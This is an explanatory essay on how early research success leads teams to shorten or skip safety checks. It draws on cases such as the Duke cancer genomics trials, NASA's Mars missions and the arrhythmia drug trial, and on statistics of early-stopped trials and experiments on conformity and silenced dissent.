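# How early research success leads teams to skip safety checks, and what happens to those who object

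## What early success, safety checks and dissent mean here

Research that could harm people usually includes safety checks, such as a second trial, a test on fresh samples or a review by outsiders. Sometimes a team gets a striking result before these checks are finished, people want to move faster, and those in charge shorten, postpone or drop the remaining checks. Many of the well-documented cases come from medicine and spaceflight, because deaths and lost spacecraft lead to public inquiries. The question of whether to finish the checks now also comes up at companies that build AI systems.

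In one example, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published tests in 2006 that they said could predict, from gene activity in a tumour, which chemotherapy drugs would work on it. By April 2008 Duke had opened three trials that used such tests to guide treatment for people with lung or breast cancer. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) found that the tests had gone into trials "at a very early stage in the discovery research". The group reported that its test for one drug, cisplatin, had worked on ovarian cancer cells and ovarian tumours. Duke first used that test to choose treatment for people with lung cancer, although the group had not reported trying it on lung tumour samples. The report called this omission a critical flaw.

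Two statisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, corresponded with the Duke group from November 2006 to June 2007 and still could not reproduce the results. The three trials had enrolled 127 patients by July 2010, and all three had ended by February 2011. The researchers retracted the 2006 paper in January 2011 because they could not reproduce crucial experiments, and the US Office of Research Integrity later found Potti guilty of research misconduct. The success was not real, but the doctors and patients who relied on the paper did not know that and responded as they would to a real success.

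### The terms

An *early result* is a first success that comes before a team has finished its planned safety work. It can be a trial outcome, a working prototype, a run of safe flights or a good test score. A *safety check* is any test, review or approval that a project must pass before its next step and that could stop or delay that step. A review that nobody would act on therefore does not count, even if it is called a safety check.

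*Dissent* is an objection to the course a group is taking, made by someone who belongs to the group or works for it. Baggerly and Coombes were critics but not dissenters by this definition. The dissenter at Duke was Bradford Perez, a medical student who joined Potti's laboratory in August 2007. *The Med Student's Memo* (Perez, 2015), which he wrote in the spring of 2008, describes how the laboratory got its good scores. To test a predictor, researchers hold back some samples, build the model on the rest and see whether it classifies the held-back samples correctly. Perez found that his colleagues had removed samples that did not fit, in one case more than half of the samples, which raised the score without improving the model. He also objected to filtering the data before the test in a way that, by his account, could produce accuracy above 90% on random samples.

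*Voice* means telling someone who could act about a concern. *Silence* means having the concern and keeping it back. The same person can do both within a few months, as Perez did: he had worries for a while and waited until he was certain of them. He then went to Potti and Nevins, and came away with his objections labelled a "difference of opinion". He left the laboratory and gave up authorship on at least four manuscripts. Nevins asked him not to send his letter to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which was funding his research year, according to an email quoted in The Cancer Letter's *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti’s Lab* (2015). (Psychologists who study silence speak of groupthink, the pull towards agreement in a close group, and of psychological safety, the belief that speaking up will not bring punishment.)

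*Stopping authority* is the recognised power of a person or committee to halt a project or release without its leaders' consent. Perez had no such authority, but Duke's deans presumably did. The Cancer Letter reports that they received the warning in March and April 2008, just as the breast cancer trial was opening.

The *burden of proof* is the responsibility for making the case, and it can fall on those who think the next step is safe or on those who think it is not. A rule can assign it openly. After a hepatitis drug killed five trial patients in 1993, the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) called independent safety monitoring especially important in trials where doctors might mistake a side effect for the disease or for a response to treatment. For other trials, it recommended that a sponsor who wanted to go without a monitor should have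 to show that none was needed. More often the burden shifts without anyone deciding that it should. Perez complained that nobody had explained why his concerns were wrong, and the trials went ahead in the meantime.

A *near miss* is an event that ended well but could have ended in harm with worse luck. Some early results are near misses that nobody has recognised, and a run of safe flights may contain several.

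### From good news to a skipped check

The claim that early success leads teams to skip checks involves a sequence of events. A good result raises expectations within the team and among its funders and the public. Someone sets or promises a date for the next step. The remaining check then looks like a formality, because everyone believes they know what it will show and its only visible effect is delay. Anyone who still has doubts now has to prove that the next step is dangerous, when earlier the team would have had to prove it was safe.

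Experiments give some support to the first part of this pattern. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Raters scored the near-miss manager about as well as the successful one, and both differed clearly from the manager who failed. In further studies, people who had heard about a near miss chose riskier options than people who had not. They felt less at risk, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. If teams behave the same way, an engineer's estimate of the probability of failure may not reveal the change. Not all near misses have this effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, distinguish near misses that produce complacency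 from those that prompt action. Choices in an experiment also differ from a real team's decision to drop a safety check. Diane Vaughan's *normalization of deviance* describes a slower version inside an organisation, in which a departure from the rules comes to count as acceptable because nothing bad has followed.

Perez's memo partly fits the sequence. He thought that after the 2006 paper, people assumed predictors were easy to make. When new ones failed, the laboratory adjusted the samples without checking whether the old ones had ever worked.

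To support the claim that early success leads teams to skip safety checks, a case should show that the check was still scheduled when the early result came in, and that the people who cut it relied on that result in deciding to do so. If they had already cut the check for lack of money, the early result explains little.

### How a check fails

A check can fail in four ways, and they call for different remedies.

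- The team omits it. Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999, is a clean example of the failure, if not of its cause. Young (2000), in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, told Congress that engineers had tested the landing system with its touchdown sensors wrongly wired, and did not repeat the test with the wiring right. The probable cause of the loss was a false touchdown signal that shut the engines off too early. Later tests on a similar lander tripped the sensors in four runs out of five, Spaceflight Now reported.
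- The team shortens it, with less time, fewer cases or less evidence than the question needs. When Duke had two outside reviewers examine the gene tests in 2009, Nevins could decide which criticisms and documents they saw, according to The Cancer Letter's *New Perspective on Nevins and Potti*.
- The team does it after the decision. The same Duke review had this fault as well: the first trial had been running for more than two years. By then a bad finding would have meant telling patients that a faulty test had guided their treatment. The trials resumed in early 2010.
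- The team does it, gets an unwelcome answer, and someone overrules the answer. NASA managers launched the shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite their engineers' concerns about the cold.

More testing does not help when a safety check was overruled, because the information was already there but no one had the authority to act on it. An omitted check is a different problem, because nobody had the information.

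### Other explanations

Early success is only one reason people skip safety work. Others are money, competition and poor information. The decision to skip it may also have been a reasonable risk that turned out badly.

Mars Pathfinder's success probably does not explain why NASA underfunded the two Mars missions that failed in 1999. Pathfinder landed in 1997 to great public excitement, as the first complete Mars mission under a NASA policy called Faster, Better, Cheaper. Two years later, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander failed within three months of each other. Young's team found that these two spacecraft, which NASA ran as one project, had been short of money "from the start", by at least 30%. Together they cost about $190 million, slightly less than Pathfinder alone, and carried about three times as much science. MacCormack (2004), in *Management Lessons from Mars*, notes that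 a small spacecraft typically takes more than four years from drawing board to completed mission, so the budget very probably predates Pathfinder's landing. On his account, NASA kept demanding faster and cheaper missions before it knew how the earlier ones had turned out, which is a different problem from overconfidence after a success.

The other explanations also apply to this case. Young listed an aggressive proposal from the contractor, Lockheed Martin, among the reasons for the thin budget, which looks like competition for work. Poor information also contributed. Managers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the project for NASA, believed they could not ask for more money, and NASA headquarters took their silence for agreement. The orbiter's navigators received data in English units instead of the metric units the specification required. But they saw odd readings on the way to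 Mars and did not find the cause, so ignorance does not fully excuse the failure.

The hepatitis drug, fialuridine, is the case in which going ahead was most plausibly a reasonable bet. In short early trials, it sharply reduced the amount of virus in patients' blood. Some patients' liver enzymes rose, which is ordinarily a sign of liver damage. In hepatitis B, however, enzymes also rise when the body is clearing the virus, and the investigators took the rise as a sign of success. A longer trial with 15 patients followed in 1993. One patient's liver failed on June 25, and the investigators halted the trial the next day. Five patients still died, because the damage developed late and continued after the drug was stopped.

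Reviewers disagreed about what this showed. The Institute of Medicine committee found no negligence and no information that should have led the investigators to avert the disaster. A National Institutes of Health panel had reached much the same view, calling the deaths apparently "an unavoidable accident", according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994). But the Food and Drug Administration accused investigators and companies of breaking reporting and protocol rules, and Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that heeding the toxicity seen in animals would have prevented every death.

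The committee makes the stronger case on negligence. The investigators had worried about an earlier patient's strange death, discussed it with outside pathologists and the regulator, and told the new patients about it. But the early result did shape what happened. It offered a second, more hopeful explanation for a warning sign, and that explanation was medically sound. None of the four kinds of failed check describes this well, because the liver tests took place on time but the early result changed how people read them.

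### Judging after the fact

Everyone who assesses these cases knows how they ended, which can lead to *hindsight bias*. In experiments from 1975, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), Fischhoff reported that people who learn an outcome judge it to have been more likely all along, see different facts as relevant, and mostly do not notice the change. Attempts to replicate this famous finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists one success from 2021, with 890 participants and a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations, and two failures from 2024 and 2025. Hindsight bias is a reason to be cautious about inquiry reports, but not to dismiss them.

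For the fialuridine review, a committee interviewed 19 trial patients about how well doctors had explained the risks. The three who still had nerve damage all felt that the doctors had played the risks down, while most of the others thought the discussion had been frank. Their illness may have biased their memory, or it may have given them more reason to remember exactly what they heard.

A second distortion is *selection on the outcome*. Disasters lead to inquiries, but a skipped check that did no harm mostly leaves no record. Suppose a hundred teams skip a test and one of them kills someone. Investigators examine that one team, find the skipped test and name it as a cause, perhaps rightly. But they can't tell how risky it is to skip the test, because they have no data on the other ninety-nine teams. MacCormack complained that NASA held no detailed postmortems on successful missions, so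 Pathfinder may have involved as many mistakes as Polar Lander without anyone knowing.

The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000) reviewed three successful missions alongside three failed ones. It credited Pathfinder with an experienced manager, adequate margins and sound engineering. But the team already knew which missions had succeeded, and six missions is a small sample. Deep Space 1 succeeded despite thin margins and an inexperienced manager, though its launch could be delayed by several months, unlike those of the Mars missions.

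Delay can also do harm. Launch opportunities for Mars come roughly every 26 months, so one more test can delay a mission by two years. In medicine, delay harms patients. When researchers were testing fialuridine, the only approved drug for chronic hepatitis B suppressed the virus in just a third of patients, and the untreated disease can end in liver failure or cancer. The Institute of Medicine committee doubted that the benefits of much heavier safety reporting would outweigh its drawbacks, which included slower access to treatment and the risk of abandoning a drug that further testing would have shown to be safe and effective. Those losses seldom lead to an inquiry either, since no one can name the patients a drug would have saved. Young accepted that missing a launch date was serious but thought that launching unready was worse, and he was speaking about machines that NASA could build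 again.

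## Clinical trials: why early good results mislead and who may act on them

Medical researchers have often had to weigh the harms of delay and haste, and they have worked out in some detail how far to trust an early good result. In a randomized trial, they assign patients by chance to a new treatment or to a control group, which gets a placebo or the usual care. They then compare the groups on an endpoint chosen in advance, such as death within a year. One group will always do somewhat better by luck, which makes it hard to tell whether the treatment had a real effect.

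### Why a first success usually looks better than it is

A trial's estimate of a treatment's effect will differ from the true effect, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that difference. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing.

Suppose the true effect equals one standard error, and the team announces its result only if it is significant. The smallest result the team can announce is 1.96 times the truth. Results that large turn up in about 17% of such trials, and on average they are about 2.5 times the truth. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) gives the formula for that average. Statisticians call this exaggeration the *winner's curse*, and it requires no misconduct or bad method.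 Each trial's estimate is right on average, and the exaggeration comes entirely from announcing only the significant results.

How much a significant result exaggerates the effect depends on the study's *power*, its chance of reaching significance given the true effect. By the same formula, a trial with 80% power exaggerates by only about an eighth. At 13% power, the announced effect averages 2.9 times the truth, according to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020). *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) reports a simulation by Andrew Gelman and John Carlin in which, at 6% power, the announced effect was nearly ten times the truth. About one significant result in four also pointed in the wrong direction, making a harmful treatment look helpful. First studies tend to have low power because they are small, and van Zwet and Cator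 note that the power of pilot studies is often extremely low.

They also found signs that researchers filter their results this way. Of the more than a million results they plotted from medical papers published between 1976 and 2019, strikingly few fell short of statistical significance.

An inflated first result can also make the follow-up trial too small to correct it. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* gives the example of a drug that seems to cut the rate of a bad outcome by 35%, when the real reduction is 8%. The researchers plan the second trial around the 35% and conclude that 500 patients will be enough. By the usual formula, they would need to observe nearly 27 times as many bad outcomes to detect the real effect. The second trial finds no effect, and people conclude that the drug has stopped working or that someone made a mistake, when the original estimate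 was too high.

Small early trials can also miss harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 100, there is a 37% chance that none of the patients in a trial that gives the drug to 100 people will have it. So when a team is deciding whether to hurry, it is likely to overestimate the benefit and may have no data on a serious risk.

Van Zwet and Cator propose correcting striking estimates by *shrinkage*, which means pulling them back towards zero. The amount depends on how large real effects usually are in the field. If they are typically about the size of the standard error, the right correction is to halve the estimate. This works well in fields with hundreds of earlier trials. A team with the first result in a new field has no such record, so it has to guess how much to shrink its estimate.

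### Looking at the data before the end

Many trials include *interim analyses*, looks at the data before all of it is in, so that researchers can stop if the treatment is plainly harmful or plainly works. Every look gives luck another opportunity. If researchers look five times at evenly spaced points, and stop as soon as a result passes the ordinary 5% test, a useless treatment will pass at some point in about 14% of trials. (Five separate trials would give 23%. The figure is lower here because each look includes the data from the looks before it.)

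In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a set of stopping boundaries that keeps the total at 5% by demanding much stronger evidence early on. For five looks, the values are these:

| Look | Share of data collected | Standard errors needed | Equivalent p-value | Apparent effect needed, compared with the last look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 5 times |
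| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 | 1.25 times |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 | the same |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment does nothing. A team that looks at the data early faces a threshold at the last look that is only slightly stricter than the usual 0.05. The pattern is the same for other numbers of looks. For four looks, the online textbook chapter *Truncated studies* lists thresholds of 0.0001, 0.004, 0.019 and 0.043.

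These boundaries limit how often a useless treatment passes for a good one, but they do not prevent early results from exaggerating a treatment's effect. A trial can stop at the first look only if the apparent effect is at least five times as large as the one that would have sufficed at the end, and few treatments have effects that large.

Dirk Bassler and colleagues measured the exaggeration in real trials in a 2010 study in the medical journal JAMA. Their protocol, *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, describes the plan to compare trials that had stopped early with other trials of the same question. They found 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit, covering 63 questions, and 424 matching trials that had not. Reviewers with medical expertise, who did not know the results, decided which trials matched. The team compared relative risk, which is the risk of the bad outcome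 with the treatment divided by the risk without it. In the trials that stopped early, it was on average 0.71 times the figure in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). So if the other trials showed that a drug cut heart attacks by 20%, a typical early-stopped trial would have shown a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials taken together did not show a significant benefit.

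The gap was just as large in trials that had used a formal stopping rule. It was greatest in those with fewer than 500 events (deaths, heart attacks or whatever else the trial was counting). Most early-stopped trials fall well below that number. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, an earlier review of 143 such trials, found that the median trial had stopped after 66 events, with an apparent halving of the risk. The published reports of 135 of these trials omitted information readers needed to judge the decision to stop, such as the trial's planned size or whether a stopping rule had guided the decision.

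In a letter to JAMA, *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, critics accused Bassler's team of a "scientific and logical error" that they said invalidated the 2010 study's conclusions. The comparison does have a weakness, because trials that run to their planned end are the ones in which no lucky streak triggered a stop. As a group, they probably underestimate the benefit slightly, which accounts for some of the 29% gap. The size of the bias is therefore open to doubt, but its direction follows from the same arithmetic as the winner's curse.

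### Why good news makes risks seem smaller

Some experimental evidence suggests that people don't judge risks separately from benefits, which makes an inflated estimate of the benefit more damaging. In a mental shortcut that psychologists call the *affect heuristic*, people judge both how useful and how dangerous something is by whether they feel good or bad about it overall.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) ran the best-known test, reported in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read short texts about either the risks or the benefits and rated everything again. Students given the high-benefit text on nuclear power read that it needs no imported oil and could supply almost unlimited electricity,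 but read nothing about its safety. Even so, students who read the high-benefit texts lowered their risk ratings, on average, for all three technologies. A text about nuclear power's good safety record also raised its average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, while lowering its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61.

This was only a tendency. The texts moved the target rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

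In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues had 54 students in Western Australia rate 23 activities and technologies, about half of them under a 5.2-second time limit. If people judge risk and benefit by feeling, time pressure should make them rely on feeling more, and their ratings of risk and benefit should become more opposed. The average within-person correlation between the two ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference was in the predicted direction but borderline even on a lenient test (p = 0.05, one-tailed), so it is weak support for the idea that deadlines make teams more prone to this error.

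The main finding has held up better. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the text experiment in a preregistered study of 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high benefits lowered the average risk rating by 0.62 points out of ten, but reading about low benefits did not raise it. If research teams respond the same way, a striking success would make the work feel safer, and a disappointing result would not by itself restore their caution.

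That is quite a big "if", because the participants were members of the public rating familiar technologies, and 0.62 points is a modest shift. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither they nor the original team showed that feeling is the cause. People may instead reason that a useful technology would not have lasted if it were dangerous. The NASA staff in Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments are closer to the people who make such decisions, and they also felt safer after a good outcome.

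### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed several drugs to prevent sudden death after a heart attack. The drugs suppressed extra beats, in which the heart's main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and causes these beats, which can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Suppressing them therefore seemed likely to save lives.

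The drugs did suppress the beats, as the early result showed. But suppression was a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters to patients, and nobody had shown that the patients lived longer.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial assigned heart attack survivors to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo, as *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes. Some doctors thought the placebo group was unethical because it would deny patients a treatment widely accepted as effective. Organizers of the 1954 polio vaccine trial had faced a similar objection. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and randomized only those whose extra heartbeats a drug had suppressed. By the standard of the day, treatment had therefore already succeeded for everyone in the main comparison.

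In April 1989, on the advice of the trial's monitoring board, the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to those drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The trial continued with moricizine until 1991, when the investigators stopped that too.

No doctor could have discovered this from their own patients. People who have had a heart attack sometimes die suddenly, so when a patient did, the doctor would naturally have blamed the disease, and might even have thought the patient had needed a higher dose. Only someone who could count deaths in two similar groups, and knew which group was which, could see the excess deaths.

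Most of the doctors' confidence came from early success. They had a plausible mechanism and a result they could see on each patient's heart tracing, and they treated the remaining question as answered. The check came after the decision, when the drugs were already in wide use. Money also played a part, though how large a part is disputed. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* sets out two readings of the case. In the standard one, by the philosopher Jeremy Howick, doctors trusted reasoning about mechanisms when they should have waited for statistics. Another philosopher, Bennett Holman, calls it massive sponsorship bias, in which the drug industry's financial interests shaped what doctors believed. The two readings are compatible, because the good surrogate result gave drug companies something persuasive to promote.

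The result also did not cover everyone who takes these drugs. Doctors still use flecainide for some rhythm disorders that start in the upper part of the heart, in patients without structural heart disease. According to *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, the excess deaths do not extend to such patients. The paper cites a comparison of two groups of treated patients, 236 and 154 people, whose six-year survival did not differ significantly. This is much weaker evidence than a randomized trial, and the data on the larger group came from the drug's manufacturer.

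### Who sees the data and who decides

The idea of having a separate group monitor a trial's results dates from 1967, when outside advisers recommended it to the US National Heart Institute. The advisers reasoned that someone had to review the accumulating data to protect patients, and that the people running a trial could not be expected to do so with full objectivity. Such a group is now called a *data monitoring committee*, or a data and safety monitoring board. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes how one should work.

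The trial's sponsor, usually a drug company or a public funder, appoints the data monitoring committee, often jointly with the trial's steering committee. Most members are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician. A high-risk trial may add an ethicist. Members receive a fee but should have no other continuing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no role in running the trial. The FDA also advises against members with strong known views on the treatment. Before the committee first looks at the data, and ideally before the first patient joins, the committee and the sponsor agree on a written charter that sets out the schedule, the analyses and the criteria for stopping the trial.

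The committee meets in two parts. Company staff and investigators can attend the open part, which covers matters such as recruitment and dropouts. In the closed part, a statistician from outside the company presents the results by treatment group, which only the committee and that statistician see. Because the company doesn't know whether the results favor its drug, it can't hurry in response to good interim results or quietly adjust the trial in response to bad ones. At Duke in 2009, by contrast, the head of the laboratory could influence what the outside reviewers saw.

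The committee should see data on benefit as well as harm, because a side effect that would be unacceptable in a useless drug may be tolerable in one that saves lives. The FDA says it is usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial early for harm than for benefit.

A monitoring committee can only recommend stopping a trial, and the sponsor makes the final decision. *Rationale and design of EXPLORE*, the plan for a trial on reopening blocked heart arteries, similarly provides for a monitoring board of independent cardiologists and a biostatistician but leaves all final decisions about changing the study to the trial's executive committee.

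The data monitoring committee still has considerable influence. A sponsor that rejects its advice overrules the only people who have seen the comparison. The sponsor must also investigate any recommendation based on serious side effects and may have to report the finding to the regulator. The FDA asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation, whether or not the side effects are serious. I would guess that this influence matters more than who formally has the power to decide.

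US rules require a monitoring committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. For other trials, the sponsor decides, though the FDA strongly recommends a committee where patients are at risk of death or serious illness. This is weaker than the rule the Institute of Medicine proposed after the fialuridine deaths. The FDA's draft guidance is not yet final, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*.

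The people who know most about a treatment have usually worked with its developers, so a strict independence rule would exclude them. The FDA therefore lets them speak to the committee on limited terms, without seeing the comparative results.

### The cost of waiting

One objection to this caution is that it withholds a good treatment. If a new drug seems to be cutting deaths by a third halfway through a trial, it is hard to tell the next patient that chance will decide whether they get it. In *Ethical issues in stopping randomized trials early because of apparent benefit*, Mueller, Montori and colleagues accept that investigators may feel obliged to stop for this reason, but argue that stopping raises serious ethical problems of its own.

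Those who object to stopping a trial early argue partly that the trial has not yet established the benefit it seems to show. A drug that appears to cut deaths by a third may cut them by a tenth, or not at all. Doctors will then weigh an inflated benefit against the side effects for every later patient, and these patients usually far outnumber the people in the trial. A trial that stops early also provides less evidence about rare harms and about how long the benefit lasts. Investigators do not all agree that an early stop settles the question. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, a plan for following up 210 early-stopped trials, points out that researchers who start or continue a similar trial afterwards implicitly reject the claim that ethics required everyone to have the treatment.

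The stopping boundaries also shorten the wait for the treatments where delay would do the most harm. If a treatment is so good that the full trial would be expected to show an effect of five standard errors, a trial using the five-look boundaries has close to an even chance of stopping by the second look and about a nine in ten chance by the third. A useless treatment has almost no chance of crossing the boundary at the first look.

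This does not fully answer the objection. A trial of a treatment with a real but moderate benefit will often run to the end, and some patients in the control group will die who would have lived on the treatment. No stopping rule can avoid that, because halfway through a trial a moderate benefit and a lucky streak look the same. But the control group can also be better off, as in the arrhythmia trial, where the patients thought to be losing out by getting a placebo were safer than those who got the drug.

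### Without a control group or a fixed endpoint

Much of the research in which people skip safety checks is very different from a drug trial. Rocket launches, for example, have no placebo group. Some of the lessons from trials still apply to this research, but others depend on features that only trials have.

The winner's curse can occur almost anywhere, because it requires only noisy measurements and selection of the best result. Suppose a laboratory builds ten equally good prototypes, tests each once and presents the top scorer. On average, that score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high. Retesting the same prototype on fresh material would remove this apparent advantage, which is a good reason to keep the second test.

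The stopping boundaries are harder to transfer. The 14% figure is calculated for a known number of looks and a known definition of success. A team that can change its measure after seeing the results has an unknown number of chances to succeed, so nobody can calculate the right correction. The team can still write down beforehand which result would make it stop. This doesn't guarantee an error rate, but it makes a bad result harder to explain away.

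The missing control group is the most serious loss, because without one a committee can't easily tell harm caused by the new treatment from harm that would have happened anyway. That is how the harm from the arrhythmia drugs went unnoticed. Researchers sometimes compare their patients with records of earlier ones, and the FDA says a monitoring committee can be useful in such trials, though it gives little detail. RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance* reports that the Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device makers, complained that the draft seemed to overlook trials without control groups. The complaint is slightly overstated, but the guidance is plainly written with drug trials in mind.

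Without a comparison, people tend to count successes, but a run of successes proves less than it seems to. If a machine runs 20 times without trouble, that record is still compatible, at the usual 5% level, with a true failure rate of almost 14% per run. Even a control group is not enough if the endpoint is poor. Software companies such as OpenAI run A/B tests with control groups, but what users do with a product may be as poor a guide to whether it is good for them as extra heartbeats were to survival.

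Other fields could most easily copy the separation between the people who judge the warning signs and the people who want to go ahead, because it requires neither statistics nor a control group. It would be a weaker safeguard there than in medicine, where a drug company needs the regulator's approval to sell its product and the regulator can ask what the committee advised. If no one outside has to approve the next step, an organisation can reject its committee's advice and go ahead without telling anyone.

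## Experiments on why team members stay silent and when dissent helps

A monitoring committee can only weigh the warning signs that reach it. The first person to notice a problem is often someone junior who works close to it, like Bradford Perez at Duke. They must then decide whether to tell colleagues who are pleased with how the work is going. Psychologists have tested how people behave when everyone around them disagrees with them, and what groups do with facts that only one member knows. Other researchers have asked employees why they kept a concern from their managers.

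### One person against a unanimous group

In the 1950s Solomon Asch tested whether people would deny something they could plainly see because everyone else in the room denied it. He seated seven to nine male college students in a classroom and asked each to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth (Asch, 1955, *Opinions and Social Pressure*). All but one were working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The remaining student sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of the others answer before his turn.

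The task was easy enough that people make mistakes less than 1% of the time without group pressure. When the majority unanimously gave a wrong answer, 123 students also answered wrongly 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of the students never went along with the majority, while some did so nearly every time.

Asch interviewed the students afterwards, and they gave different reasons for their answers. Some who yielded had quickly decided that they must be wrong. Others said they had not wanted to spoil his results, and some took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Some who held out had come to believe that the majority was right but felt obliged to report what they saw. A safety review needs people like that, because someone who says "I probably misread it, but the gauge looked high to me" gives the group an independent observation, even if they doubt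 it themselves.

Students made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. The rate stayed at about that level with groups of up to 15. When one other person in the room gave the correct answers, students made only a quarter as many errors. Errors still fell, to 9%, when Asch planted a dissenter whose answers were further from the truth than the majority's.

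After the partner had answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, students gave in about as often as those who had been alone from the start. Errors rose less when he instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. If this carries over to the workplace, a colleague who shares a doubt in private but drops it in the meeting may help the other doubter no more than one who never agreed.

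Some psychologists think their field describes these experiments too pessimistically. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that about 68% of answers on the critical trials were independent, and *Rethinking conformity and imitation* calls the experiments "a powerful testament to divergence". The numbers are right, but how reassuring they are depends on how many people noticed the problem. If five engineers have seen the same crack, the team can still learn of it when one or two keep quiet. If only one has seen it, a one-in-three chance of silence is a serious weakness.

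The effect has been replicated fairly well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus and found an error rate of 33%. They cite an earlier analysis by Rod Bond and Peter Smith, who pooled 44 close replications and found an average error rate of 25%. Results have been less consistent when researchers changed the task, according to *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*.

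Asch's students lost nothing by being wrong, so Franzen and Mader paid half of their participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer. The error rate fell, but 25% of the answers still followed a majority that was visibly wrong, and the payment was small. Franzen and Mader also describe an experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, in which 90 people did eyewitness tasks alongside two others who gave wrong answers. The chance of a $20 prize for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, and other studies of payment have conflicting results. Still, the finding is plausible, because people who badly want the right answer and can't work it out themselves have good reason to copy their colleagues. Judging whether a new drug or a rocket is safe is much harder than judging which line is longer.

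Everyone in Asch's room was also looking at the same lines. In a research team, people disagree partly because they have seen different things.

### When each member knows a different warning sign

Suppose three people must decide whether to start a larger trial of a drug. They all know two pieces of good news, and each also knows one warning sign that the others do not.

| Team member | Good news | Warning sign |
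|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The first patients improved, and none of them dropped out | One patient has numb feet |
| Toxicologist | The same | Two rats had liver damage |
| Chemist | The same | One batch broke down in storage |

If every item carries equal weight, each person sees two reasons to go ahead and one to wait, so all three arrive in favor of going ahead. Between them, however, they have two reasons to go ahead and three to wait. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because members can see the better choice only by combining what they know. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example of a jury in which everyone knows the same two incriminating facts, but each of three exonerating facts is known to only one person.

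Talking does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A piece of good news goes unmentioned only if all three people leave it out, so it comes up 87.5% of the time. Only one person knows each warning sign, so it comes up half the time, and all three warnings come up in only one meeting in eight. If just two come up, only the person who didn't mention the third knows all of them.

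*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the first well-known experiment of this kind. Students at Miami University in Ohio met in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. Some groups received all the facts. In the others, each member received all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each person. The experimenters warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

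Candidate A was chosen by 15 of the 18 groups whose members knew everything, but by only 7 of the other 38. In one version, candidate B was in much the same position as the drug in the example, because each member knew all four of his good points but only one of his four bad points. B won in 15 of the 21 groups given that version, but in only 2 of the 18 fully informed groups.

The discussions mostly strengthened the opinions people had brought with them. Afterwards, members of the partly informed groups remembered more of the winner's good points than before, but not significantly more of his bad points. Most members had already known those good points before the discussion. All seven partly informed groups that chose A happened to include at least two people who had preferred him from the start.

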